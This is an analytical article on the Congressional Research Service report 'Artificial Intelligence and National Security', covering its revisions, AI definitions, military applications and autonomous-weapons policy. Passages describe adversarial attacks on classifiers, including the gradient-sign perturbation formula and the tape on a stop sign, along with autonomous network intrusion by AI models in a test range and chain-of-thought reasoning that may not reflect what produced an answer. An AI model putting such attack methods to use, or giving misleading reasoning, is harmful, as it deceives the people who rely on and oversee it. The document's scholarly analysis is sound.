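# The Congressional Research Service report "Artificial Intelligence and National Security" (R45178)

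## How the report was written and revised

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, wrote *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (R45178) for the United States Congress. CRS first issued the report on the military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) on 26 April 2018 and revised it until at least 10 November 2020. It is about forty pages long and covers what the US Department of Defense (DOD) does with AI, what makes the technology hard to buy and use, the programs of China and Russia, weapons that select their own targets, and the decisions lawmakers face on these issues.

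The report's broad judgment about AI's effect on combat hardly changed between versions, though its evidence and authorship changed more. In the first version, Daniel S. Hoadley and Nathan J. Lucas (2018) reported that a small number of analysts expected AI to have minimal impact on combat, while a larger number expected an effect at least evolutionary and perhaps revolutionary. By November 2020, "a larger number" had become "most".

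### CRS and its readers

CRS works only for Congress. Its staff serve committees and members of both chambers and both parties through published reports, confidential memoranda, briefings and testimony. The Congressional Research Service's *About Site & FAQs*, a guide to its public collection, commits the agency to examining "all sides of an issue" and presenting the impact of policy alternatives, but not to choosing among them. This is probably because the same document goes to a member who wants to ban a weapon and to a member who wants to fund it, and a recommendation would put their shared staff on one side. R45178 therefore says that Congress "may consider" a step, and when it says that Congress "should" do something, it is usually reporting an analyst's opinion.

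The report is neutral between parties, but it largely takes for granted that the United States should seek an advantage, and its options differ over how to secure it. Hoadley and Lucas closed the first version with the hope of keeping AI "pointed in a direction that preserves U.S. national security", and the 2020 version ends on the continued efficacy of the US military. CRS says in its guide that its products do not aim to cover the academic literature fully or to address matters outside the deliberations of Congress, so the omission of a technical paper is weak evidence of carelessness.

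For most of its history, CRS gave its reports only to Congress, and outsiders got them from members or private collectors. A March 2018 spending law, P.L. 115-141, required official publication. According to East Carolina University's catalog entry for Hoadley and Lucas (2018), the CRS site gives access, under this law, to all versions published since that year. R45178 appeared a month after the law, and the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that had long posted CRS reports, announced it within days. Anyone may reproduce the full text because US government works carry no copyright. Several archives now hold copies, and their details do not always agree.

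### Authors and versions

The April 2018 cover lists Hoadley, a US Air Force Fellow at CRS, and Lucas, a section research manager there. The November 2019 cover lists only Kelley M. Sayler (2019), a CRS analyst in advanced technology and global security. The November 2020 cover lists no one. In that version's first footnote, CRS credits Hoadley with the original report and Sayler with the updates, but does not mention Lucas.

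Catalogers and citing authors have confused the report's authorship and versions. The university catalog still lists the whole series under Hoadley and Lucas. The government's National Technical Reports Library credits a 2020 copy to "K. M. Slayer", a misspelling of Sayler. EveryCRSReport, a public archive, has placeholders instead of the authors' names in its copy of the 2018 text. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications* (2024) lists Sayler's 2019 version and the 2018 version as separate works. They are two stages of one text and share long passages, so a claim that appears in both does not have two independent sources.

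| Date | Author | What marks the version |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2018 | Hoadley and Lucas | Definition of AI from pending bills; open letter on autonomous weapons in the introduction |
| 30 January 2019 | Sayler, revising Hoadley | Definition from Section 238; National Defense Strategy in the introduction |
| 21 November 2019 | Sayler, revising Hoadley | DOD spending on AI put at $927 million for fiscal year 2020 |
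| 19 or 26 August 2020 | Sayler, revising Hoadley | DOD spending put at a proposed $2.5 billion for fiscal year 2021 |
| 10 November 2020 | Sayler, revising Hoadley | Marked "Version 10"; latest known text |

The August date is an inference from *Congress Needs to Keep Up with AI*, an article on the national security news site The Cipher Brief. The article describes the updated report as "released last Wednesday" and says the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated air combat contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, ended "last week". The trials finished on 20 August 2020, which makes the release date either 19 or 26 August.

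The table is probably incomplete. Under CRS's rules, any revision of a report's content gets a new version number, and the last page of the November 2020 text is marked version 10. That would leave about five versions missing from the table, some of them perhaps very small corrections. It is unclear which version the National Technical Reports Library holds. The abstract of that copy describes "the U.S. Department of Defense (DOD) and other nations" as developing military AI, as the 2019 versions do, while the November 2020 summary uses "the United States and other nations". The copy could therefore be the August text, a lost version from earlier in 2020, or the November 2019 text under a later catalog date.

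There is no known version later than November 2020. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) cites that revision, and in February 2026 EveryCRSReport still had the November 2020 text as its current copy.

### Structure and method

The chapters stayed in nearly the same order from version to version. The report opens with an introduction and a chapter of definitions. "Issues for Congress" starts by page 4 or 5, ahead of most of the evidence, which suits readers who have to make decisions. The next chapter covers military applications, from intelligence analysis to lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. Later chapters cover the obstacles to adoption, foreign competitors, and the traits of AI that help or hurt in combat, such as speed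 and unpredictability. The last chapter sorts forecasts of AI's effect on war into minimal, evolutionary and revolutionary.

Within this structure, Sayler renamed "AI Acquisitions Challenges" to "Military AI Integration Challenges" and added a heading on personnel there. The revision also added deepfakes, which are realistic forgeries of images, sound or video, to the applications and gave international institutions their own chapter. It cut three of the nine figures, including a chart of DOD spending on AI contracts from 2012 to 2017.

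Hoadley and Lucas based R45178 on congressional testimony, official strategies and directives, think-tank studies, a great deal of defense journalism, and interviews. The 2018 footnotes cite conversations between late September and late October 2017 with, among others, an officer on Project Maven (DOD's effort to find objects in drone footage with computer vision), the director of the intelligence community's research agency, two officials in the Pentagon's research office, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Most of the people interviewed worked in government and were close to the programs under discussion.

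The passage on whether DOD needs more money for AI is typical. In favor of more funding, Hoadley and Lucas cite the general in charge of Project Maven, a report by the Army Science Board, and a witness who told a Senate committee that federal research funding was flat. They then present the view of "critics of increased federal funding", citing the National Security Strategy and a White House budget memorandum in support. They end with "some analysts", who reply that the military cannot easily adopt commercial AI.

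Readers can learn from the report what a law requires, what an official said under oath, and which disputes were active in Washington in a given year. Its plurals, however, are an unreliable guide to how many people hold a view. In 2018 the report said that "some experts in the national security community" thought it irresponsible to spend public money duplicating commercial research, but the footnote cites only conference remarks by the chief technology officer of the Central Intelligence Agency. The report also describes the lack of an independent body to set safety standards as "perhaps the most immediate policy concern among AI analysts", citing a single conversation at the standards institute.

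The revisions left at least one forecast out of date. In 2018 Hoadley and Lucas wrote that "some experts" expected the current family of algorithms to reach its full potential in "another 10 years". Their source was Dai Kim, a Pentagon research official whom CRS had interviewed in October 2017. The November 2020 version kept both the sentence and the source, so a forecast for about 2027 now read as a forecast for 2030.

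A second case is the footnote for the claim that experts generally agree human-level AI is many decades away. In 2018 the footnote was "Ibid., pp. 7-9", which referred to a White House report of October 2016. By November 2020 a new footnote preceded it, so "Ibid., pp. 7-9" now refers to a 2020 primer from DOD's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. This is almost certainly a slip, since the page numbers are the same, and it makes an opinion from 2016 appear to date from 2020.

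R45178 is still a reasonable guide to the debate, but each claim is only as reliable and current as the source in its footnote. Secrecy also limits the report, since its spending figures are unclassified and the January 2019 version mentions a DOD strategy for AI that was classified.

### What counts as AI

Every version that survives in full opens with the caveat that researchers have no agreed definition of AI, then divides AI roughly into narrow and general. Narrow AI means algorithms for specific problems, such as image recognition or game playing, and includes every AI system that existed at the time. General AI means systems with human-level intelligence across a broad range of tasks. The most common approach to narrow AI is machine learning, in which a program derives its own procedure from large sets of training data and then applies it to new cases.

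For a legal definition Hoadley and Lucas had only proposals. They quoted companion bills of December 2017, H.R. 4625 and S. 2217, neither of which Congress had passed. That August the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019, the yearly law that sets defense policy, supplied something firmer, and from January 2019 CRS used it. For the purposes of its Section 238, AI includes:

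1. a system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learns from data and improves;
2. a system, in software, hardware or another form, that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
3. a system whose design aims at human-like thought or behavior, for instance a neural network or a cognitive architecture;
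4. a set of techniques, machine learning among them, designed to approximate a cognitive task;
5. a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that reaches goals by perceiving, planning, reasoning and acting.

The first two items repeat the pending bills almost word for word, so the change affected the definition's legal standing more than its substance. The items are alternatives, and the fourth covers techniques while the others cover systems. Some depend on what a machine does and others on what its designer intended. The definition is broad enough that a missile-defense battery in automatic mode, with no machine learning, would arguably meet the first item. A footnote in the 2020 text cites a critique by the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to DOD. The board preferred a shorter but hardly narrower definition of AI as information-processing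 techniques for performing a goal-oriented task, together with the means to reason in pursuit of it.

Section 238 also told the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition of AI by 13 August 2019. In January 2019, before the deadline, CRS wrote that no official US government definition "currently exists". In November 2019, three months after the deadline, CRS changed this to "yet exists" and gave the date without saying that it had passed. Steven Aftergood (2019) noted the missed deadline in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security, and More from CRS*, writing "that was not done." CRS left its sentence unchanged in November 2020.

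The lack of an official definition of AI made spending on it hard to compare. According to the 2020 text, DOD's unclassified investment in AI grew from just over $600 million in fiscal year 2016 to $2.5 billion in fiscal year 2021. The first figure comes from an analysis of contracts by Govini, a data company. The second comes from DOD's budget request and, as CRS notes in parentheses, includes autonomy. The latest figure in the report a year earlier was $927 million. Some of the increase is surely real spending, but the 2016 and 2021 figures do not measure the same thing. The Cipher Brief repeated those two figures without mentioning autonomy.

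### A different opening

Hoadley and Lucas opened the 2018 report with three signs that AI had become a concern for governments. China had published a plan in July 2017 to lead the field by 2030. Vladimir Putin had declared that whoever led in AI would "rule the world". Elon Musk and 114 co-signers from the technology sector had warned the United Nations in an open letter that autonomous weapons would let wars be fought on a greater scale, and faster than humans can comprehend. They asked for a way to prevent an arms race and protect civilians.

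The January 2019 version replaced the letter in the opening with the US National Defense Strategy of January 2018, which lists AI among the technologies that will ensure the country can "fight and win the wars of the future". The references to China and Putin stayed. Hoadley and Lucas had already cited the strategy in their last chapter, so this was a choice about what to put first. Removing the letter took out the opening's only call for restraint, leaving an account of how the United States, China and Russia all want the lead in AI.

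The introduction still includes the question of what limits, if any, Congress should impose on military AI. In the same January revision, CRS added that about 25 states had called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, but it put this several pages later, under "Issues for Congress".

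## Military uses of AI, technical limits and barriers to adoption

Hoadley and Lucas treated AI as a component of other systems. Algorithms are harder to count than ships because they are built into equipment such as drones and radars or used in work such as maintenance. Hoadley and Lucas therefore grouped AI applications by military function. In 2018, most of these applications were tests or plans, with Project Maven the main exception.

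### What the military wanted from AI

DOD started Maven in April 2017 because it had more drone video than analysts could watch. CRS cites a DOD source for the figure of over 11,000 drones, each recording more than three National Football League seasons of footage a day. An ordinary drone could not record that much, because three seasons came to 768 regular games at the time, and one hour of play from each would fill 32 days. The figure may be for special sensors with many cameras.

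Hoadley and Lucas reported, based on an interview with a Maven officer, that the team had first installed its computer vision software at 10 sites and planned to reach 30 by mid-2018. The software was meant to identify hostile activity "for targeting", so Maven was closely connected to the use of force from the start, although it did not fire weapons itself. In November 2019, Sayler still expected Maven to become the first mission of DOD's new AI center. A year later, she had removed that passage and named predictive maintenance and disaster relief as the first missions.

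Maven has since grown well beyond drone video. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite, drone and other data on one map and helps staff choose targets. NATO bought a version in 2025. The system resembles the "common operating picture" that CRS described in its discussion of command and control. Commanders were getting information from many sources in different formats, with duplicates and contradictions, and AI would "theoretically" merge it into one display. CRS said later systems might also find new routes for messages when an enemy cut a link, or offer commanders a menu of possible actions.

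Logistics is a less contentious use of AI. Air forces usually repair an aircraft when something breaks or on a schedule for the whole fleet. With predictive maintenance, software uses sensor data from each aircraft to estimate when it needs an inspection or a new part. The F-35's logistics system already did this, and the Army hired IBM to do the same for its Stryker armored vehicles, using 17 sensors on each.

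The report's versions differ on a second IBM project, which involved shipping spare parts. In April 2018 Hoadley and Lucas wrote that the Army believed AI could save up to $100 million a year after analyzing 10% of shipping requests. In January 2019 Sayler wrote that human analysts were already saving about $100 million a year by analyzing that 10%, and that AI could cover the rest.

In cyber defense, conventional tools look for known malicious code, so an attacker can evade them by changing small parts of it. Software that has learned a network's normal traffic can flag behavior nobody has seen before. CRS's main example is the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA on an isolated network of seven computers. Each team's program had to patch flaws in its own software while attacking the others, and the programs fixed in seconds what usually took months. However, the software was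 custom-made for the contest, so the result is limited evidence of how such programs would perform on real networks.

General-purpose models can now do much harder things. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had compromised a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The conditions favored the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. But the network was hardened, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in.

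Forged audio and video received only a brief mention in the report's chapter on Russia until Sayler added material on deepfakes in January 2019. She warned that adversaries could use forgeries to spread false news reports or blackmail diplomats. DARPA was paying for detection tools, but forgers can train their own systems to evade them, so she expected a continuing contest between forgery and detection.

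The CRS report describes uncrewed vehicles at length. In one Air Force test, an uncrewed F-16 reacted to weather and obstacles that nobody had programmed it to handle. Such jets were meant to accompany crewed fighters and carry extra weapons or jam enemy electronics. The Marine Corps had a cargo vehicle that was still remote-controlled. The report also covers swarms, in which each vehicle senses its neighbors and cooperates with them without central control. In 2016 the Navy had five boats patrol a four-by-four-mile section of Chesapeake Bay together and intercept an "intruder", and another Pentagon office tested 103 small drones dropped from the air.

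Much of the appeal is low cost. A single cheap drone may be powerless against an F-35, but a swarm might overwhelm it. Sea Hunter, an uncrewed vessel for tracking submarines, would cost about $20,000 a day to operate, compared with about $700,000 for a destroyer. The comparison overstates the savings, since a destroyer also carries missiles and can do many other jobs. It was also unclear how well such a vessel would track submarines. *AI, Robots, and Swarms* (CNA, 2017), a study by a research center that works for the Navy, listed tracking submerged targets and obeying the rules for preventing collisions at sea among the challenges for uncrewed surface vessels.

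### How AI systems fail

CRS treats unpredictability as a possible advantage as well as a defect. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with moves that surprised experts, and a military system that surprised an enemy in this way would be useful. But such systems also make mistakes no person would make. One program, trained mostly on formal text such as Wikipedia articles, could not interpret Twitter posts. Civilian software may likewise fail in combat, where conditions differ from its training data.

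Using AI at scale makes its failures worse. If one analyst misreads an image, the next will probably not make the same mistake, but copies of an AI model share its flaws, so they can all fail at once and in the same way. An enemy who finds one weakness can use it against every copy. CRS also warns of "technical debt", its term for the risk that systems that each pose little danger can become dangerous when they interact.

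The panda is the report's clearest example of a deceptive input. Researchers took a picture that a classifier had correctly labeled a panda and added a faint distortion. People could see no difference, but the classifier now labeled the picture a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. CRS calls the distortion "random", which is a mistake. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, who published the experiment in 2014, calculated it from the classifier itself:

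x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the classifier's internal settings and J its error. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the error, and ε is a very small step in that direction. With random noise of the same strength, the classifier would probably still have labeled the image a panda. The experiment is therefore better evidence about deliberate attacks than about accidents, although CRS discusses it under "Predictability".

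Attacks of this kind also work on physical objects. Researchers who had access to a classifier's algorithm and training data put a few pieces of tape on a stop sign, and the classifier identified it as a speed limit sign. A team at MIT later made a classifier label a picture of machine guns as a helicopter without access to its algorithm or training data. Hoadley and Lucas described a military version, in which a classifier mistakes a tank for something harmless, such as an antelope.

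CRS overstates how good image recognition was in 2010. The 2018 and 2020 versions of the report both say it surpassed human performance that year. But the best program in that year's leading contest got more than a quarter of its images wrong, and programs passed the human benchmark only around 2015.

The January 2019 version also added a discussion of algorithmic bias. Sayler cited facial recognition programs that showed racial bias because their training images lacked diversity, and language programs that developed gender bias. She worried that such bias could go undetected in systems with lethal effects, but gave no military example.

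The best-performing systems also could not explain their results. Researchers who studied a program for finding curtains discovered that it looked for a bed first, because most of the curtains in its training images were in bedrooms. The program could get the right answer for a bad reason, and testing it on more bedrooms would not have revealed the problem. Without explanations, military testers have no audit trail to check, and operators may trust a system too much or too little. Dawn Meyerriecks, a senior technology official at the CIA, said, "Until AI can show me its homework, it's not a decision quality product." Current models often write out their reasoning, but this only partly addresses her objection, because researchers have found that the written steps do not always match what produced the answer.

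### From acquisition to integration

The chapter on barriers to adoption was originally titled "AI Acquisitions Challenges" and had no subdivisions in April 2018. In January 2019, Sayler retitled it "Military AI Integration Challenges" and divided it into four parts: technology, process, personnel and culture. The new title fits better because several of the problems begin after DOD has bought the software.

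Commercial AI products differ in how much they must change for military use. Aircraft maintenance software needs only small adjustments. A self-driving car depends on good maps, satellite positioning and data from other vehicles, but its military counterpart may have to drive off-road while an enemy jams the signal. Hoadley and Lucas made a further argument that Sayler dropped. A Carnegie Mellon University program had beaten four people over 120,000 hands of poker, a game in which opponents hide information and bluff. War involves more of both than driving does, but a Pentagon official told CRS that companies might have little incentive to build AI for such conditions.

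The chapter's best-known number is the average of 91 months DOD took to get a system from an analysis of alternatives, which defines what the system must do, to initial operational capability, when the first users can put it to work. Commercial companies delivered software in six to nine months. Sayler attributes the 91 months to a "2017 internal study" and cites CNA. In 2018 Hoadley and Lucas also cited a March 2009 report on information technology by the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel. The average probably comes from that older report. If so, it describes programs from before the current wave of AI.

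The comparison is also somewhat inexact, since the 91 months run from the first requirements to use in the field. DOD could move faster when it wanted to. Maven had a prototype in combat by December 2017, eight months after the project began. Critics replied that DOD would have to repeat this at scale, which is a fair point because Maven was a small project led by a general.

Companies had their own reasons to avoid working with DOD. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed 12 companies that had chosen not to work with DOD, and all 12 blamed the complexity of its buying process. These interviews help explain why companies refuse, but they don't measure how many refuse. Other companies feared losing their intellectual property because DOD was pressing for broad rights to data and software.

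DOD also struggled to hire AI experts, partly because it paid much less than companies did. In response, one program brought in technology workers for a year or two. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, proposed a program more like the military reserves, in which DOD would pay for a person's technical education in return for two days of training a month and two weeks of exercises a year.

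Sayler describes cultural resistance inside and outside DOD. A Maven officer said the project disrupted established jobs without always bringing an obvious benefit, and some analysts feared that the services would reject AI that threatened their favorite hardware. Nearly 80% of surveyed leaders at top Silicon Valley companies rated the technology community's relationship with DOD as poor or very poor.

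### Company refusals and permitted uses

The best-known refusal came just after the first version of the report. Sayler writes that in May 2018 Google employees successfully lobbied the company to withdraw from Maven and "refrain from further collaboration with DOD". The second part is overstated, because Google decided not to renew its Maven contract but said the next month that it would keep working with the military in other areas. Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, opposed such refusals and warned that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies refused to work with DOD.

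By 2025 the dispute had shifted from whether companies should work with the military toward how the military could use their products. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025. That summer DOD made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In early 2026 DOD, by then also known as the Department of War, insisted on being able to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. DOD declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. CRS was concerned about companies refusing to sell to DOD, but did not discuss the possibility that a company would set conditions on the use of what it sold.

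### Three forecasts of war

Sayler kept the three forecasts of AI's effect on combat almost unchanged.

The case that AI will have minimal impact rests mostly on possible obstacles. The safety problems may be insoluble, or progress could stall, as it did in earlier "AI winters". Armed forces tend to stagnate in peacetime, and exaggerated promises may put users off. CRS is inconsistent about who holds this view. In the summary it attributes the view to "a small number of analysts", but in the chapter it writes that it is "difficult to find an expert" who thinks AI will be inconsequential in the long run.

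On the evolutionary view, AI speeds up existing weapons and staff work, but it remains narrow and needs human oversight. War involves human choices that no machine can fully predict. Rivals can also buy much of the same commercial technology, so any advantage may be brief. Work and Shawn Brimley, in one of the main studies CRS cites for this view, expect "sharp discontinuities in the conduct of warfare", which sounds more like the third forecast.

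CNA gives an example that supports a lasting role for humans. In a 2005 chess tournament open to any mix of people and computers, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who had stronger machines, because the amateurs had a better method of working with their computers. The example is weaker now because chess programs have become so strong that a human partner adds little.

The forecast that AI will revolutionize warfare assumes that whoever gathers and uses information fastest will win. AI would speed up decisions and favor large numbers of cheap weapons over a few expensive ones. Some expect people to make only the strategic decisions while machines plan and fight the battles. But if machines act faster than people can decide, people may lose control. Speed could also give an advantage to whoever strikes first, and unpredictable systems operating close to each other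 could start a fight by accident. Hoadley and Lucas added that a military with no soldiers at risk might behave more provocatively, and asked whether destroying an uncrewed system would be an act of war, but Sayler later cut both points.

The forecasts differ mainly on whether people will continue to make the decisions in battle and whether rivals will keep up. In November 2020, CRS wrote that AI had "not yet entered the combat arena in a serious way", which is hard to square with the report's opening account of Maven's use in Iraq and Syria. The claim is now out of date. In Ukraine, both sides have used large numbers of cheap drones, some with software that guides the last part of the flight, much as the revolutionary forecast described. But each side has copied the other quickly and neither has gained a lasting advantage, so the evolutionary forecast still seems to fit better overall.

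### "Many decades" to General AI

The evolutionary forecast assumes that AI will stay narrow for some time. CRS's claim that General AI was many decades away, which it kept through 2020, supports that assumption. The claim comes from a White House report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council shared the consensus view of "the private-sector expert community" that General AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, quotes the passage, and the news site Slator also reported the wording.

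CRS turned this into a stronger claim, because "many decades" suggests a much longer wait than "at least decades," which twenty or thirty years would satisfy. The council's passage does use the phrase "many decades," but to describe how long researchers had already tried, with little success, to reach General AI by expanding narrow systems. Experts also disagreed more than CRS implied. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 45 years, and a 10% chance within nine.

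Later developments have undercut the council's doubt about expanding narrow systems. Today's leading models grew out of a narrow technique, predicting the next word in a text, which developers scaled up enormously. The council's examples of narrow AI were translation, strategy games and self-driving vehicles, each of which then needed its own system. A single model can now translate, write software, do research mathematics and break into a computer network.

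Whether today's AI counts as General AI depends on the definition. CRS requires human-level intelligence across "a broad range of tasks", and there is a good case that the best models of December 2026 meet that standard. The council's definition is stricter, requiring the "full range of cognitive tasks", and current models still fail at some things that people find easy. Even under that definition, the estimate of "many decades" now looks much too long.

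## Autonomous weapons and DOD Directive 3000.09

The most important correction in R45178 concerns whether the US military may build LAWS. In April 2018 Hoadley and Lucas wrote that DOD had "delayed LAWS development indefinitely on moral grounds" and that its leaders continued to affirm a "prohibition". In January 2019 Sayler replaced this passage with a statement that the military had no LAWS in its inventory, but that there were "no legal prohibitions on the development of LAWS".

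Sayler described the policy correctly, and the 2018 text did not. Both passages describe the same policy, since DOD issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and made no major change to it until 2023. When the directive came out, the Federation of American Scientists reported that its guidelines were meant "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended attacks. Such guidelines would make little sense for weapons that DOD had forbidden. The directive lets some autonomous weapons go through the ordinary approval process and requires approval from three senior officials for the others.

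Hoadley and Lucas noted that the directive permits supervised defensive systems and nonlethal electronic attack, and they probably took these exemptions for a full list of what DOD allowed. Sayler points out in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on LAWS policy (IF11150) that news reports have made the same mistake.

The 2018 passage described DOD's practice better than its rules, since the public knew of no American LAWS. Sayler's sentence also needs some qualification, because the directive is an internal policy that DOD can tighten or loosen without a vote in Congress. In addition, the law of war forbids any weapon that its users cannot direct at a military target, whether or not the weapon is autonomous.

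### How the directive works

DOD must design every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon so that the people who command and operate it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use of force. DOD has deliberately not defined the appropriate level. In a 2018 paper for international talks, the US government explained that the level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgment does not require manual control. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to release a weapon, and leave the individual shot to the machine. Many campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which suggests closer involvement in each attack, but they have not agreed on a precise definition either.

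Each weapon must also pass DOD's weapons review and repeat it after any change to its operating state. This is awkward for machine learning because a weapon that kept learning in the field would keep changing after DOD had tested it.

Senior officials must also approve autonomous weapons, and a limited type of semi-autonomous weapon, both before development and before fielding. In the November 2019 version, Sayler named the approving officials as the under secretary for policy, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for either acquisition or research. Her January version named an acquisition office that DOD had split in two almost a year earlier.

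Human-supervised weapons that defend a crewed base or vehicle at close range do not need senior approval, as long as they do not target people. Autonomous weapons that use "non-lethal, non-kinetic force" against equipment do not need it either.

A warship gun that finds and shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can stop it is an autonomous weapon under the directive because it selects its own targets. It needs only the ordinary review because it defends a crewed ship and fires at missiles. If the Navy set the same gun to fire at people, the exemption from further review would no longer apply.

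A jammer that detects enemy radars and selects which ones to disrupt is exempt from senior approval, even if nobody supervises it. If the same software launched a missile at a radar, DOD would need that approval because the force would be kinetic.

A munition that searches an area, classifies people as enemy fighters and attacks them fits neither exemption. The directive allows DOD to build such a weapon if it passes its reviews and the senior officials approve it at both stages, whereas according to the 2018 report DOD could not build it. When the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the legal review. If an operator had first selected the group of fighters, the munition would count as semi-autonomous and would normally not need senior approval. The need for senior approval can therefore depend on what counts as a human selecting a target.

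### Smaller changes to the text

A table in the 2018 report sorted systems by the human's place in the "loop". With a human in the loop, the machine waits for approval after each task. With a human on the loop, it continues unless the operator intervenes. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises it or can stop it. Hoadley and Lucas said they had adapted the table from the directive, but its categories differ from the directive's. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft is semi-autonomous under the directive, yet it does not wait for approval after launch. The directive also treats human-supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon, while the table put them in a separate class.

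Hoadley and Lucas also included a ten-level scale of automation common in academic work. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything. At level 5 it acts only if a person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto, and at level 7 the computer acts first and then informs the person. The scale is helpful for thinking about missile defense, where an operator may have only seconds to veto. But one level cannot describe a whole weapon, because a drone might navigate by itself and still need permission to fire.

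Sayler had cut both the table and the scale by January 2019. She replaced them with an explanation, closer to the directive, that DOD classifies weapons by what the machine does without human intervention, such as selecting and engaging targets, and not by how complex it is.

The report's description of LAWS also changed. The April 2018 and January 2019 versions say that LAWS require computer vision and advanced machine learning. From November 2019 the report mentions only "sensor suites and computer algorithms", which is more accurate because the directive's definition does not require AI. Israel's Harpy, a 1990s drone that searches for radar signals and dives into their source, arguably meets the definition with much simpler technology. In November 2019 Sayler wrote that LAWS "generally do not yet exist". A year later she wrote only that they were "not yet in widespread development".

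Revisions to the report changed the meaning of one quotation. In July 2017 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Senate committee that he was "an advocate for keeping the restriction, because we take our values to war". He added that it was not reasonable to "put robots in charge of whether or not we take a human life". Hoadley and Lucas quoted both statements as support for the supposed prohibition. By January 2019 Sayler had removed the first and kept the second, introducing it with "Despite this policy". Selva had been defending a limit he believed was in force, but in the revised report he appears to be worried that the policy allows too much.

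All versions also report Selva's view that the military would have to study LAWS to find their weaknesses, since potential adversaries were pursuing them. In November 2019 Sayler added a supporting statement from Mark Esper, then secretary of defense, who had said earlier that month that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including for lethal strikes. This is stronger evidence of how the companies marketed their drones than of what the drones could do. The November 2020 version, published one day after President Trump fired Esper, calls him the "former" secretary.

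### Ban, regulation or neither

CRS gives very little space to the case for banning autonomous weapons. In its list of issues for Congress, the report says that some states want a ban "due to ethical considerations", then devotes several sentences to the possible drawbacks of any limits.

The moral argument is essentially Selva's, that a machine should not decide to kill a person. Supporters of a ban add that it may be hard to hold anyone responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, because nobody chose those victims. Opponents reply that the commander who released the weapon is still responsible, and that soldiers already use weapons whose victims they never see. Land mines are an example, but they only weakly support the opponents' case because most states have banned antipersonnel mines, largely for this reason.

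CRS reports a fear that strict controls would also restrict AI that could be adapted for lethal use, and hold back other military or even commercial technology. Whether that happens depends on how a treaty is worded. A rule about selecting and engaging targets would not have to cover navigation or maintenance software, but an inspector might struggle to tell a permitted drone from a forbidden one if only their code differed.

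Paul Scharre, whom CRS quotes as "one expert", told a UN meeting in November 2017 that giving up some technology could mean losing forms of automation that "could make war more humane". He also warned against a "headlong rush into a future of increasing autonomy". His first point is a better argument against a broad ban than against a narrow one, because software that calls off a strike when it detects civilians could save lives without needing the power to start one.

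The main military argument against limits is that rivals may not accept them. Hoadley and Lucas reported that many people expected the United States to lose a strategic advantage if others built LAWS and it did not. A treaty would prevent this loss only if rivals joined and obeyed it. LAWS could also keep working where an enemy has cut the link to their operators. However, an arms race could lead states to field poorly tested weapons, which would make accidental fighting more likely.

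Regulation is a compromise between these positions. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and limiting the targets, places and times for which others may be used. This seems the most practical option, because it leaves room for missile defense while addressing the uses that cause most concern. Compliance would be hard to verify, but states have banned other weapons, including blinding lasers, without strong inspections.

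### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or endanger civilians. They first held informal yearly meetings of experts, then agreed in 2016 to set up a formal group of government experts. The group first met in November 2017 and reached no official conclusions. Hoadley and Lucas quoted an observer who called the meeting "chaotic and ultimately inconsequential".

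They also wrote that Russia had announced it would not abide by a ban. The Russian paper they quoted was less direct, objecting that work on LAWS should not restrict the benefits of autonomous technology. Sayler dropped this passage in January 2019, although Russia's attitude matters for judging whether a treaty could work. She reported that the group had met three times by then without agreeing on a definition of LAWS. Later that year the states adopted eleven nonbinding guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

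Sayler put the number of states calling for a ban at about 25 in both 2019 versions and about 30 in November 2020. The later figure is probably right, but its footnote still cites a list that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups, published in April 2018. The campaign's count also included China, which wanted to ban the use of such weapons but not their development. Thirty states were only about a quarter of the convention's members, and most of the 30 were not major weapons producers.

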